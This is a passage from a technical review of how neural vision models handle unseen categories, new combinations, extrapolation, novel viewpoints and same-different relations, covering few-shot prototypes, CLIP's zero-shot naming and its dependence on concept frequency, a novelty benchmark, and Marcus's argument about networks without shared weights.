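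Dyballa and colleagues also found that the last layer was not always the best one for unseen classes. The best features came from the first third of the network in ViT, from intermediate layers in two other networks, and from the final stage in Swin. Each network's pattern was similar on photographs and calligraphy, so the researchers attributed it to architecture. But they tested only one pretrained network of each type, so they could not separate the effect of architecture from that of size or pretraining. During fine-tuning, clustering of the trained classes tended to improve along with accuracy, while clustering of the flowers often levelled off and in most networks fell at least once. An engineer who needs features for new classes may get better ones from an earlier layer or by stopping training sooner.

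### Learning a class from a few pictures

Learned features appear to separate unseen classes much better in an earlier study with broader training. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) used a convolutional network trained on the thousand ImageNet-1K classes and tested it on a thousand others from the larger ImageNet collection. The new classes included the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and the numbat, a striped marsupial.

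The learning method resembles weight imprinting and leaves the network unchanged. The researchers average the features of a few labelled coatis to get a coati prototype, do the same for numbats, and assign each new picture to the class with the nearer prototype.

With five pictures per class, this method was right 98.6% of the time on average over all pairs of new classes, where guessing would give 50%. With one picture per class it was right 92.0% of the time, and prototypes that the researchers derived from the class names alone did about as well. With five pictures, accuracy was only 56% when the network had random weights and 66% when the researchers compared raw pixels, so most of the success came from what the network had learned. These figures are not comparable with the probe scores for flowers, because many of the pairs are easy to tell apart. Two classes picked at random are more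 likely to be as different as a gorilla and a pepperoni pizza than as similar as a tulip and a poppy.

Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the accuracy for each pair. They picture each class as a cloud of points, one for each picture's features. For a test picture of a coati, the probability of an error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Leaving out minor terms,

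SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(D × m) + O₂/m + O₁)

Here m is the number of labelled pictures per class. The signal S is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by the average squared spread of the coati cloud. Errors decrease as the distance between the classes grows relative to their spread.

The bias B is the squared spread of the numbat cloud divided by that of the coati cloud, minus one. If coatis vary more than numbats, B is negative and coatis are misclassified more often. A single picture of a highly variable class is often far from the centre of its cloud, so other members of the class may be closer to the wrong prototype.

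The dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which coati pictures vary. A higher D makes learning from few pictures easier. A training picture and a test picture each deviate from the average coati. In a space with few dimensions, these two deviations often point the same way or opposite ways, so the distance between the pictures varies a great deal. With many dimensions, the deviations are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the distance hardly varies.

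Finally, O₁ and O₂ measure how much the pictures of coatis and numbats, respectively, vary along the line between the two centres. Variation in that direction harms separation the most because it moves pictures towards the other class.

Suppose S is 0.5, B is 0, both overlaps are 0.01, and D is 35, which is about the value Sorscher and colleagues measured for the trained network. With one picture per class, the top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is √(0.0286 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.22. The SNR is half the fraction, or about 1.13. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.13 about 13% of the time, so the accuracy is about 87%. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values.

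| Case | Pictures per class | SNR | Accuracy on coatis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| More pictures | 5 | 1.88 | 97% |
| Unlimited pictures | ∞ | 2.50 | 99% |
| Only 5 dimensions instead of 35 | 1 | 0.53 | 70% |
| Numbats vary less (B = −0.25) | 1 | 0.57 | 71% |

Accuracy stays below 100% even with unlimited examples, because more examples improve the prototypes but don't reduce the variation among the test pictures, which O₁ measures. A linear classifier that accounted for the shape of the clouds could be more accurate, but it would need more than a few examples to estimate that shape.

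The predictions closely matched the measured errors, including differences between classes that the average accuracy doesn't show. With one picture of each of two flowers, the method recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. In the formula, this gap comes from the bias term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

In Sorscher and colleagues' networks, accuracy on new classes rose with each layer through to the last, whereas Dyballa and colleagues often found the best features in earlier layers. The breadth of training probably explains much of the difference. A network trained to separate a thousand classes needs features for antlers, stripes, petals and much else, but with only fifteen classes it can discard any features they don't require. Sorscher and colleagues' finding that accuracy on new classes rose steadily with the number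 of training classes fits this explanation.

Broad pretraining also helps networks recognise new members of familiar classes. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) tested networks on household and medical waste, with no object appearing in both the training and test photographs. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet scored 98% to 99% on a measure that weights every class equally. A small network trained from scratch scored 81%. It had scored 97% when its training data included other photographs of the test objects, so the usual practice of splitting photographs at random had hidden most of its weakness.

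The prototype method also works on brain recordings. Sorscher and colleagues applied it to the activity of 168 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques looking at 64 kinds of object. With five examples it was right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for AlexNet, an early deep network, and 93% for the newer network on the same pictures. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of people and found that some visual areas separate classes better than others because the centres of the clouds are further apart. In most layers of artificial networks, separation improved because the number of dimensions was higher. Brains and networks therefore make classes separable in different ways, but nothing in this comparison suggests a limit that applies only to machines.

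### Familiar properties in new combinations

A network can fail on an image that combines familiar elements in a new way. For example, it may recognise a bus from the front and a tank from the side, but fail to recognise a bus from the side. Testing on new combinations is less demanding than testing on unseen classes, but it lets researchers control exactly what the training data contain.

In *Three approaches to facilitate invariant neurons and generalization to out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on four datasets. One dataset shows six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles, which gives 36 combinations. The network trained on two, three or five out of every six combinations and had to name the vehicle in the rest. Every vehicle and every angle appeared in training. The number of training pictures was always 18,000, so any improvement came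 from the diversity of the data, not the amount.

With the least diverse training data, accuracy was 20% to 70% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, depending on the dataset. At medium diversity, the drop was 10% to 50%. At the highest diversity, the drop was above 10% on only two of the four datasets.

In earlier experiments, several of the same researchers trained networks to name both an object and its viewpoint, and found the same benefit from diversity when the amount of data was fixed. But spreading the same number of pictures over more combinations lowered accuracy on the familiar ones. A single network trained on both tasks did slightly better than two separate networks on familiar combinations, but much worse on unseen ones. Better accuracy on unseen combinations was associated with neurons that responded to one kind of object from any angle, or to one angle whatever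 the object.

Sakai and colleagues then tried to encourage such neurons without changing the data. They trained for up to 1,000 passes, long after accuracy on familiar combinations had stopped improving. Separately, they adjusted a setting of batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network. They also penalised networks for giving different internal responses to two pictures from the same category. Each change improved accuracy on unseen combinations, in some cases by more than 20%. The pictures stayed the same, so much of the original failure was due to how the networks had learned from them.

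Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, extended the question to current models. They trained networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and varied the number of colours and shapes and the number of combinations seen in training. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved with more colours, shapes and combinations, but not with more pictures of the same combinations. The evaluation was designed to favour the networks, even selecting the version of each that scored best on the test itself, so a strict test does not explain the failures when training diversity was low.

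The networks with the most diverse training developed features with an additive structure, in which the features of a red square are one list of numbers for "red" plus another for "square". Uselis and colleagues proved that with this structure, two combinations for each colour and shape are enough to predict all the others. Suppose a network has never seen a red triangle but has seen a red circle, a blue circle and a blue triangle. Adding the features of the red circle and the blue triangle, then subtracting those of the blue circle, gives the features of a red triangle, because the parts for "blue" and "circle" cancel out.

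They also tested large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels. Classifiers fitted to these models' features did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests the additive structure is only partly present. One likely reason is that large datasets contain few of the possible combinations. In LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures, phrases such as "melted apple" rarely or never occur. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not fill most of these gaps.

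### Sizes and positions outside the trained range

Networks have done much worse on values beyond any in the training data than on new combinations of familiar values. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used 17 approaches to train more than 2,000 models to estimate properties such as an object's size, colour and position. Some approaches built in symmetries, some tried to learn a separate feature for each property, and some started from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

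The researchers withheld data in three ways. In the composition test, models might train on small hearts and large squares and then be tested on large hearts. The interpolation test used values between those seen in training, and the extrapolation test used values outside that range. On the most realistic dataset, photographs of objects on a robotic finger, accuracy dropped sharply in all three tests. On a simpler dataset of coloured shapes in a room, the models handled new combinations and intermediate values fairly well but still failed to extrapolate. Pretraining helped somewhat on average but did not solve the problem.

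The models' wrong answers tended to be too close to the training average. For example, if the training objects have sizes from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and the test object has size 5, a model would typically answer with something like 3, a size within the familiar range. Schott and colleagues measured this by dividing the distance between the model's answer and the training average by the distance between the true value and that average. Here the ratio is 1/3, and a correct answer would give 1. Nearly all the ratios were below 1, whatever the architecture. Different models also tended to make similar mistakes.

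When only one property was outside its training range, the models still estimated the others well. A network that misjudged the size of an unusually large heart could still locate it. The failure therefore did not spread to the rest of the representation.

The researchers also replaced the learned features with ideal ones that gave each property its own number, in both training and test pictures. The same kind of readout then estimated the properties almost perfectly, so the earlier errors came from the learned features. In the flower probes, by contrast, ViT's features were mostly adequate. Other networks might still learn features like the ideal ones, since the 17 approaches were only a sample of the methods of 2021.

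### Unfamiliar shapes from new angles

People can usually tell whether two photographs show the same object from different sides, even if they have never seen that kind of object. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks can do this too. Each trial showed an object, such as a chair, and two possible matches, one showing the same object from another angle and the other showing a different object of the same class. Guessing would be right half the time.

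People were right 89% of the time. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet averaged 70%, and versions of DINOv2 averaged 73%. The researchers then trained their own networks on 30,565 computer-generated objects from 13 classes. Networks that learned to connect different views of the same object did much better, and the best of them reached 93% on new objects from those classes. Networks with the same architectures that saw one view at a time stayed below 60%, so how the networks learned to use the views mattered more here than their architecture.

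To test new classes, O'Connell and colleagues retrained the networks without cars, then without planes, and then without chairs. Each time, the networks did markedly worse on the missing class than networks trained on all 13 classes. Learning to connect views of tables and lamps had not taught them to connect views of objects in general. The researchers had picked test pairs on which standard networks did especially badly, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

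Comparing these results with human performance would be misleading, because people have seen thousands of chairs. The researchers therefore generated abstract shapes that were new to both people and networks. Human accuracy fell to 65%, almost the same as the 64% scored by the best network, which was trained on all 13 classes. However, the network's pattern of right and wrong answers was no more similar to people's than expected by chance. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might close the remaining gaps.

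Newer models have already produced different results. None of the models in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) was explicitly trained on viewpoint, yet DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, handled new angles best. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that learns from several pictures of the same scene to work out depth and camera position. It has no built-in knowledge of geometry or objects. Without training VGGT on the task, they gave it three pictures, two of one object and one of another, and took the odd one out to be the picture it was least confident about matching with the others.

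On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2 scored 28.5. People made more errors on the trials where VGGT was less confident, and took longer on those that VGGT solved only in its later layers.

Bonnen and colleagues did not withhold any class from VGGT's training, and its scenes very probably included chairs and tables, so the result does not repeat the test with missing cars, planes and chairs. But VGGT performed close to human level on the benchmark's computer-generated nonsense objects as well. VGGT takes DINOv2's features as its input, so those features apparently contained much of the information about shape that the task requires, even though the distances between them were a poor guide to which pictures showed the same object. As with the flowers, simply comparing the features was not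 enough to use this information, but in this case further training on many views of ordinary scenes made it usable without any labels for the new shapes.

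## What is still unseen after training on web-scale data

A network needs labelled examples or some other source of information, usually words, to name zebras, no matter how well its features separate them from other animals.

### Naming a class from its attributes

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes classes by attributes such as colour, shape and habitat. Its dataset contains over 30,000 pictures of 50 animal classes, with ratings for each class on 85 attributes. The ratings apply to whole classes, so nobody has to annotate the attributes of individual pictures.

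In direct attribute prediction, the more successful of their two methods, a separate classifier learns each attribute from pictures of the training animals. Tigers provide examples of stripes, and horses provide examples of hooves. For a new picture x, each classifier estimates the probability that its attribute is present, and the system looks for the unseen class whose description fits these estimates best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give the score of a class c as

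score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m in the description of c, and p(aₘᶜ) is the share of training classes with that value. Dividing by this share gives more weight to rare values.

Suppose the training animals are horses, cows, tigers and whales. One of the four has stripes, two have hooves and one lives in water. For a picture of a zebra, the classifiers give probabilities of 0.8 for stripes, 0.9 for hooves and 0.1 for living in water.

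| Unseen class | Stripes | Hooves | Lives in water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes: 0.8 / 0.25 | Yes: 0.9 / 0.5 | No: 0.9 / 0.75 | 6.9 |
| Pig | No: 0.2 / 0.75 | Yes: 0.9 / 0.5 | No: 0.9 / 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Seal | No: 0.2 / 0.75 | No: 0.1 / 0.5 | Yes: 0.1 / 0.25 | 0.02 |

The system answers "zebra" without having trained on one. However, the zebra is new only as a combination of familiar attributes.

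Gao's (2016) lecture slides, which share the paper's title, give the results for ten withheld animals. Direct attribute prediction classified 40.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The second method, which estimated how much a picture resembled each training animal and derived the attributes from that, reached 27.8%. Ordinary classification reached 65.9%.

Later researchers took their image features from deep networks pretrained on ImageNet. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten "unseen" animals were ImageNet-1K classes, so these networks had already trained on labelled pictures of them. They proposed new test classes that avoid the overlap. According to *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), the accuracy of every method fell significantly as a result.

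### How CLIP chooses a name

CLIP learns from captions, so nobody has to draw up a list of attributes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, and another, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The vectors share one space and are compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

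CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. It compares every picture in the batch with every caption, which makes over a billion pairs. The training objective raises the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lowers that of all the others.

To classify a picture with CLIP, the user supplies a list of class names and puts each into a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, and CLIP outputs the name whose vector is most similar to the picture's. These text vectors are the rows of W in f(x) = Wφ(x), so the user can add a class just by typing its name.

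CLIP also converts the similarities to probabilities, by multiplying them by a learned factor of at most 100 and applying softmax. Suppose a picture of a zebra has a similarity of 0.30 to "zebra", 0.25 to "horse" and 0.22 to "cow". With a factor of 100, the probability of "zebra" is 99.3%. If the user leaves "zebra" off the list, the probability of "horse" is 95%. A high probability means only that one name on the list fits much better than the rest. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a confident error, in which a model of this type labelled an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky".

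CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. The best earlier attempt of this kind had reached 11.5%. But Radford and colleagues used "zero-shot" more broadly than usual, to mean unseen datasets instead of unseen categories. They collected CLIP's training pictures by searching for 500,000 terms. These included every ImageNet class, because they covered all of WordNet, the database of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes.

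*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, checked whether test pictures also appeared in the training data. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. CLIP's success is therefore not due to memorised test pictures, but this doesn't show whether the categories were new to CLIP.

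Comparing CLIP with people raises the same difficulty. Five people tried to name the breeds in 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs, choosing from 37 names. They were right 54% of the time without examples and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP was right 93.5% of the time without labelled examples. Someone who has never learned what a Birman looks like lacks information that CLIP had very probably got from captions, so the gap reflects prior knowledge more than ability to generalise. A single picture of each breed helped people considerably, whereas a linear classifier fitted to CLIP's features needed about four labelled pictures per class, on average, to match CLIP's accuracy from the names alone.

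CLIP did worse where its training data had a gap. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it scored 88%, less than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in the training data. The digits 0 to 9 are hardly new categories, so this was covariate shift. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. Its training relies on the assumption that the dataset is varied enough to make all later data effectively in-distribution, which they called naive.

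### How often a category appeared in training

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how familiar test categories were by counting how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets occurred in five collections of captioned pictures, the largest of which holds 400 million. A picture counted only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it. The paper then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

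Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples of a concept, so each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same amount of accuracy. For example, if going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds eight percentage points, gaining another eight requires going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Near-copies of the test pictures did not explain the trend. After the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets were removed from a collection of 200 million, a model trained on the rest was much less accurate, but its accuracy still depended on frequency in the same way. So did the accuracy of models trained entirely on generated pictures and captions.

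Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and concepts rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others. Udandarao and colleagues made a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for each point gained on ImageNet.

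These results are correlations, and rare concepts differ from common ones in ways besides frequency. A wormsnake looks much like other small snakes, so it might be hard to recognise even with plenty of training pictures. Removing near-copies of test pictures does not control for this. A better experiment would train copies of one model on collections that differ only in how many wormsnake pictures they contain. The published curves also average over concepts with similar counts, which hides how far individual concepts depart from the trend.

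A more important limitation for unseen categories is that the trend gives no prediction for a category that models never saw, because a logarithmic scale has no place for a count of zero. The trend only compares categories that models saw rarely with ones they saw often. The study is strong evidence that success on supposedly zero-shot tests depends on earlier exposure, but it does not measure performance without any exposure.

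Later work suggests that some of the difficulty comes from rare names rather than unfamiliar appearances. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses ChatGPT to replace rare class names with more common synonyms. In related work, Parashar and colleagues improved accuracy by replacing the scientific names of species with common English ones. Changing a name gives the model no new pictures, so in these cases the image encoder must already have had useful features that were only weakly connected to the original name.

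Longer descriptions can also help, but not always because of their content. Dong and colleagues report that adding random words to class names can work about as well as adding descriptions from a language model. So when a description improves results, that is weak evidence that a CLIP-style model combines the attributes in the description, as Lampert's method does.

### Novelty relative to a model

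Web collections have no fixed list of classes, and *OODBench* calls category-based novelty "empirically unverifiable" for models trained on them. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines novelty by a model's behaviour. It counts a concept as out-of-distribution for a model if the similarity between a picture of the concept and its name does not exceed that model's threshold. The same picture and name can therefore be novel for one model but not for another.

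The OODConceptBench benchmark uses 560 concept phrases in seven groups: fictional things, cultural blind spots, concepts affected by the passage of time, fine textures, unusual surroundings, unusual viewpoints, and pictures in which written words conflict with what is visible. In this report's terms, the groups for surroundings and viewpoints mostly test covariate shift, not new categories.

The researchers gathered 47,747 pictures by web search and image generation, and then narrowed them down. An early version of CLIP did the filtering.

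| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Remove files that fail a format check | 46,833 |
| Remove pictures close to ImageNet-1K classes | 34,963 |
| Remove pictures close to a reference set of rarer categories | 30,752 (full set) |
| Keep pictures with low similarity to their own concept | 14,285 (hard subset) |

Each model gets its own threshold because some models produce higher similarity scores than others. The researchers took 2,000 pictures from standard datasets of digits, pets and everyday objects, and found each picture's highest similarity to any of the benchmark's phrases. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of these scores exceed it. A model "recognises" a benchmark picture if the picture's similarity to its assigned phrase is above the threshold.

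The best of the 37 models, EVA02-L/14 from 2023, scored 79.8% on the full set and 59.6% on the hard subset. Average recognition did not rise steadily with release year.

| Release year | Models | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Much of this unevenness comes from the choice of models, so the averages are a poor guide to progress over time. The 2023 group includes two models from the small and medium scales of DataComp, a project that compares training datasets. They scored 1.3% and 25.1% on the full set. Without them, the 2023 averages would be 70.0% and 46.2%, and most of the dip would disappear. The hard subset consists of pictures on which the CLIP model used for filtering did badly. Three of the five models from 2021 are versions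 of that model, and they averaged 13.6% on the subset, compared with 36.6% for the other two. All four models from 2025 belong to one family.

The hard subset may also contain many mislabelled pictures, because web searches often return pictures of the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand but kept the mislabelled pictures, expecting the filters to deal with them. However, the first two filters don't compare a picture with its own label, and the third keeps the pictures that match their labels worst. A mislabelled picture is thus more likely than a correct one to end up in the hard subset, where a good model should reject it. This would help explain why all 37 models did worse there. The share of web pictures also rises from 48% in the full set to 62% in the hard subset, which fits the same explanation, although generated pictures may just be easier to match with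 their names.

The other 52% of the full set are generated pictures, which have a different weakness. Image generators also learn from captioned pictures, so a concept that a generator can draw from its name was probably not missing from web data. The choice of pictures also depends heavily on the filter settings. Moving the first filter's threshold by up to 5% in either direction gave hard subsets ranging from 4,967 to 16,786 pictures.

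Scoring by a threshold also differs from choosing a name. A model could rank the right name first while its similarity stayed below the threshold, or it could exceed the threshold for several wrong names as well as the right one. All 37 models are image-text encoders, so the scores do not apply to conversational models that reply to a picture in free text. A more basic problem is that the definition counts a concept as out-of-distribution because models fail on it, even if it was common in their training data. The benchmark can therefore show where encoders are weak, but not whether missing training examples caused the weakness.

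### Covering more categories or generalising to uncovered ones

A model can improve on such tests because its training data now cover the categories, or because it handles uncovered categories better. So far the evidence for wider coverage is much stronger. The frequency trend and the DataComp results both support this explanation. With the same architecture, recognition on the hard subset rose from 42.4% to 58.3% between DataComp's large and extra-large scales. Between the 2021 and 2025 groups, the biggest gain on the full set was for concepts affected by the passage of time, from 30.4% to 54.2%. Newer web data could produce that gain without any improvement in generalisation.

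Researchers can test generalisation itself only by withholding a category or inventing one. *The Missing Root* (2026) withheld nouns from a system that connects a small language model to a library of stored shapes. The system found suitable shapes for withheld nouns that resembled something in the library, because the language model's word vectors contained information about physical form. It could not produce a heart or a spoon if the library held nothing similar. This limit was a hard bias of the design, since new objects could only be slightly adjusted blends of stored shapes. The paper proposes either adding shapes to the library or replacing the lookup with a network that generates shapes.

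Testing models on invented objects rules out most earlier exposure to them. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) taught vision-language models the words "wug" and "wugs" from generated pictures of one or several unfamiliar creatures. The captions differed only in that word, so only the pictures showed which form was plural. The paper concludes that the models generalise beyond which words occur together, although the distinction between one and several was already familiar to them. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tests how far a new name extends by showing five models an invented object with a made-up name, then altered versions of the object.

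A single example leaves the meaning of a new word open. If someone points to a striped mug and says "gavagai", the word could mean mugs, stripes or handles. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) therefore gives models one positive example and a few negative ones. If a plain mug is not a gavagai, the word cannot simply mean "mug". A striped shirt could still be a gavagai, even though the plain mug may look more like the first example. Image encoders that relied on visual similarity struggled with such concepts. A negative example helps only if the system uses it to rule out a possible meaning, so the encoders' difficulty is not just a lack of exposure to mugs or stripes.

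## Abstract relations applied to new objects

A network can recognise a new animal by its stripes or hooves, but it must compare two animals to judge whether they are the same. Objects of any appearance can match, so a learner that has grasped the relation should be able to apply it to objects it has never encountered. Judging whether objects are the same or different is therefore a simple test of abstraction. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) point out in *Not-So-CLEVR* that newborn ducklings can learn sameness from a single training example.

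Psychologists also test relations in sequences. In *Relations between Variables* (2003), Gary Marcus describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened to three-word "sentences" for two minutes. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga", and others heard ABB. The researchers then played sentences made only of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The infants looked longer at the flashing lights that accompanied a sentence when it broke the pattern they had heard, so they must have learned something about the arrangement that did not depend on the specific words.

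### Marcus's argument

Marcus had argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that the neural networks then popular as models of the mind could not learn rules in this general form. His premise was that people readily extend a rule to any new item. For example, people who know that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000 usually guess that 1111 goes with 1111. All four examples end in 0, so the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0 at the end" fits them equally well, but hardly anyone chooses it.

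Marcus defined a network's training space as all inputs made up only of feature values found in its training data. The number 0110 was not a training example, but it lies inside this space because each of its digits appeared in the same position in some example. The number 1111 lies outside because no example ended in 1. Several of the models Marcus criticised had a separate input unit for each word or person, so every new word or person fell outside the training space.

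His last premise was that these networks cannot carry a one-to-one rule, in which every input has its own output, beyond the training space. Marcus derived this from back-propagation, the standard method of working out how much each weight should change. After each example,

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

If a unit's activity is 0, the product is 0 and the connections leaving that unit do not change.

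The effect appears in a small network with four input units connected directly to four output units. Each output is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a sum of at least 0.5 counts as a 1. The connections into the last output start at random values, say 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. For the training example 1110, the last output is 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, but its target is 0, so the error is −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the connections from the first three inputs each change by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 1 = −0.02. The connection from the fourth input changes by 0.1 × (−0.2) × 0 = 0. The table shows the result of training on all eight even numbers until the errors disappear.

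| Connection into the last output | Before training | After training | Contribution when the input is 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first digit | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| From the second digit | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| From the third digit | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the fourth digit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.2, which counts as 0. The other three outputs have learned to copy their own digits, so the network answers 1110, unless one of their untrained connections from the fourth digit happens to be large. If the connection in the bottom row had started at 0.7, the network would have copied the last digit correctly by luck.

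Marcus found the same behaviour in simulated networks with ten digits and a layer of hidden units. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of hidden layers did not help. All the outputs share the hidden units, which can develop useful features, but each output still has to learn its own connections from them. Back-propagation adjusts those connections using only that output's error, so the fourth output gains nothing from what the first three learn about copying.

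People have far more experience than a small network, and this might explain why they copy the last digit when the network does not. To test this, Marcus added an input unit that signalled whether to copy a number or invert it, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, and then to copy the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111. The last input unit had been active many times during the inversion training, but never while the network was learning to copy, and the experience from the first task did not enable the network to copy that digit in the second.

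The argument is about what these networks can learn, not what they can represent. With the right weights, the tiny network would copy every number, but Marcus stressed that training does not find those weights. He also accepted that 1110 is a reasonable answer, since no training example ended in 1. The examples leave the last digit open, so any learner needs a bias to settle it. People tend to treat all four positions alike, but an ordinary network has no such bias.

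### Networks with shared weights

Marcus's last premise holds only if training adjusts every connection separately. In a convolutional network, the connections at different positions share their weights. If the connections from each digit to its own copy must all have the same weight, training on the first three digits sets that weight to 1 for the fourth as well. The network can then copy a final 1 even if no training example ended in 1.

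Mitchell and Bowers (2021) tested this with five-digit binary numbers in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They trained two networks on the sixteen even numbers and tested them on the sixteen odd ones, averaging the results over 100 runs. The network that shared its weights across positions got 100% of the odd numbers right. The other network, identical except that it didn't share weights, got 12%, presumably because some of its starting weights were lucky.

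They also built a network for the infants' task. Its input is a grid with a row for each of twelve words and a column for each of the three positions in the sentence. A 1 marks where a word occurs.

| Sentence | Pattern | Row for "wo" | Row for "fe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wo fe wo | ABA | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| wo fe fe | ABB | 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 |

An ABA sentence always has a row that reads 1 0 1, and an ABB sentence always has one that reads 0 1 1, whichever words are used. The network applies the same two filters to every row and keeps each filter's strongest response, so a filter that learns to detect 1 0 1 on familiar words also works on new ones. Mitchell and Bowers trained the network on 32 sentences and tested it on four made of new words. It classified all four correctly in every run, while a network without the shared weights scored 45%, where guessing would give 50%. The task differed somewhat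 from the infants', because the networks learned from labelled examples of both patterns, while the infants heard only one pattern, without labels.

In 1998, Marcus had considered a critic's similar suggestion of a network that copies a single digit, together with a device that moves that network along the number. He agreed that this would copy any number but argued that it merely carries out a symbolic program, "copy each digit until none is left", in different hardware. Mitchell and Bowers partly accept the comparison, describing shared weights and rules with variables as two ways of making a system treat all words alike. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether shared weights count as symbol manipulation.

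Sharing weights removes the failure, so the limit applies only to networks that train each connection independently. Convolutional networks are also almost two decades older than Marcus's argument. But weight sharing is a hard bias, so the convolutional network for copying numbers can compute only some of the functions that the ordinary one can. For example, it could not learn to copy the first four digits and invert the fifth. Mitchell and Bowers also had to work out what to treat alike in each task, positions in one and words in the other, and build that into the network.

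### Judging new shapes the same or different

Convolutional networks have often failed to judge whether two new shapes in an image match. Input units that stayed inactive during training cannot explain this failure when shapes appear at random positions. A new shape then activates pixels that earlier shapes also activated, and the network already shares weights across positions.

Kim and colleagues trained their nine convolutional networks on 23 visual problems, with a million training pictures per problem. The networks did much better on problems about position, such as whether one shape lies between two others, than on problems about sameness. But different problems used different pictures, which might have caused the gap.

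Kim and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment in which both questions applied to the same pictures. Each picture contained small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background. In one task, the network classified the pictures by whether any two patterns were identical, and in the other, by whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. The network learned the position task almost immediately in every run. On the sameness task, more than half of the runs stayed at chance when the pictures were over 60 pixels wide, even after 20 million pictures.

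Larger patterns did not make the sameness task noticeably harder, even though there are only 512 possible patterns of 3 × 3 pixels and over 500 trillion of 7 × 7. Kim and colleagues inferred that the network was learning templates that subtract one region of the image from another. Each template works for any pattern but only one arrangement of the two patterns, so larger images, which allow more arrangements, need more templates. However, the experiment had no separate test images, so it measured only how easily the network learned.

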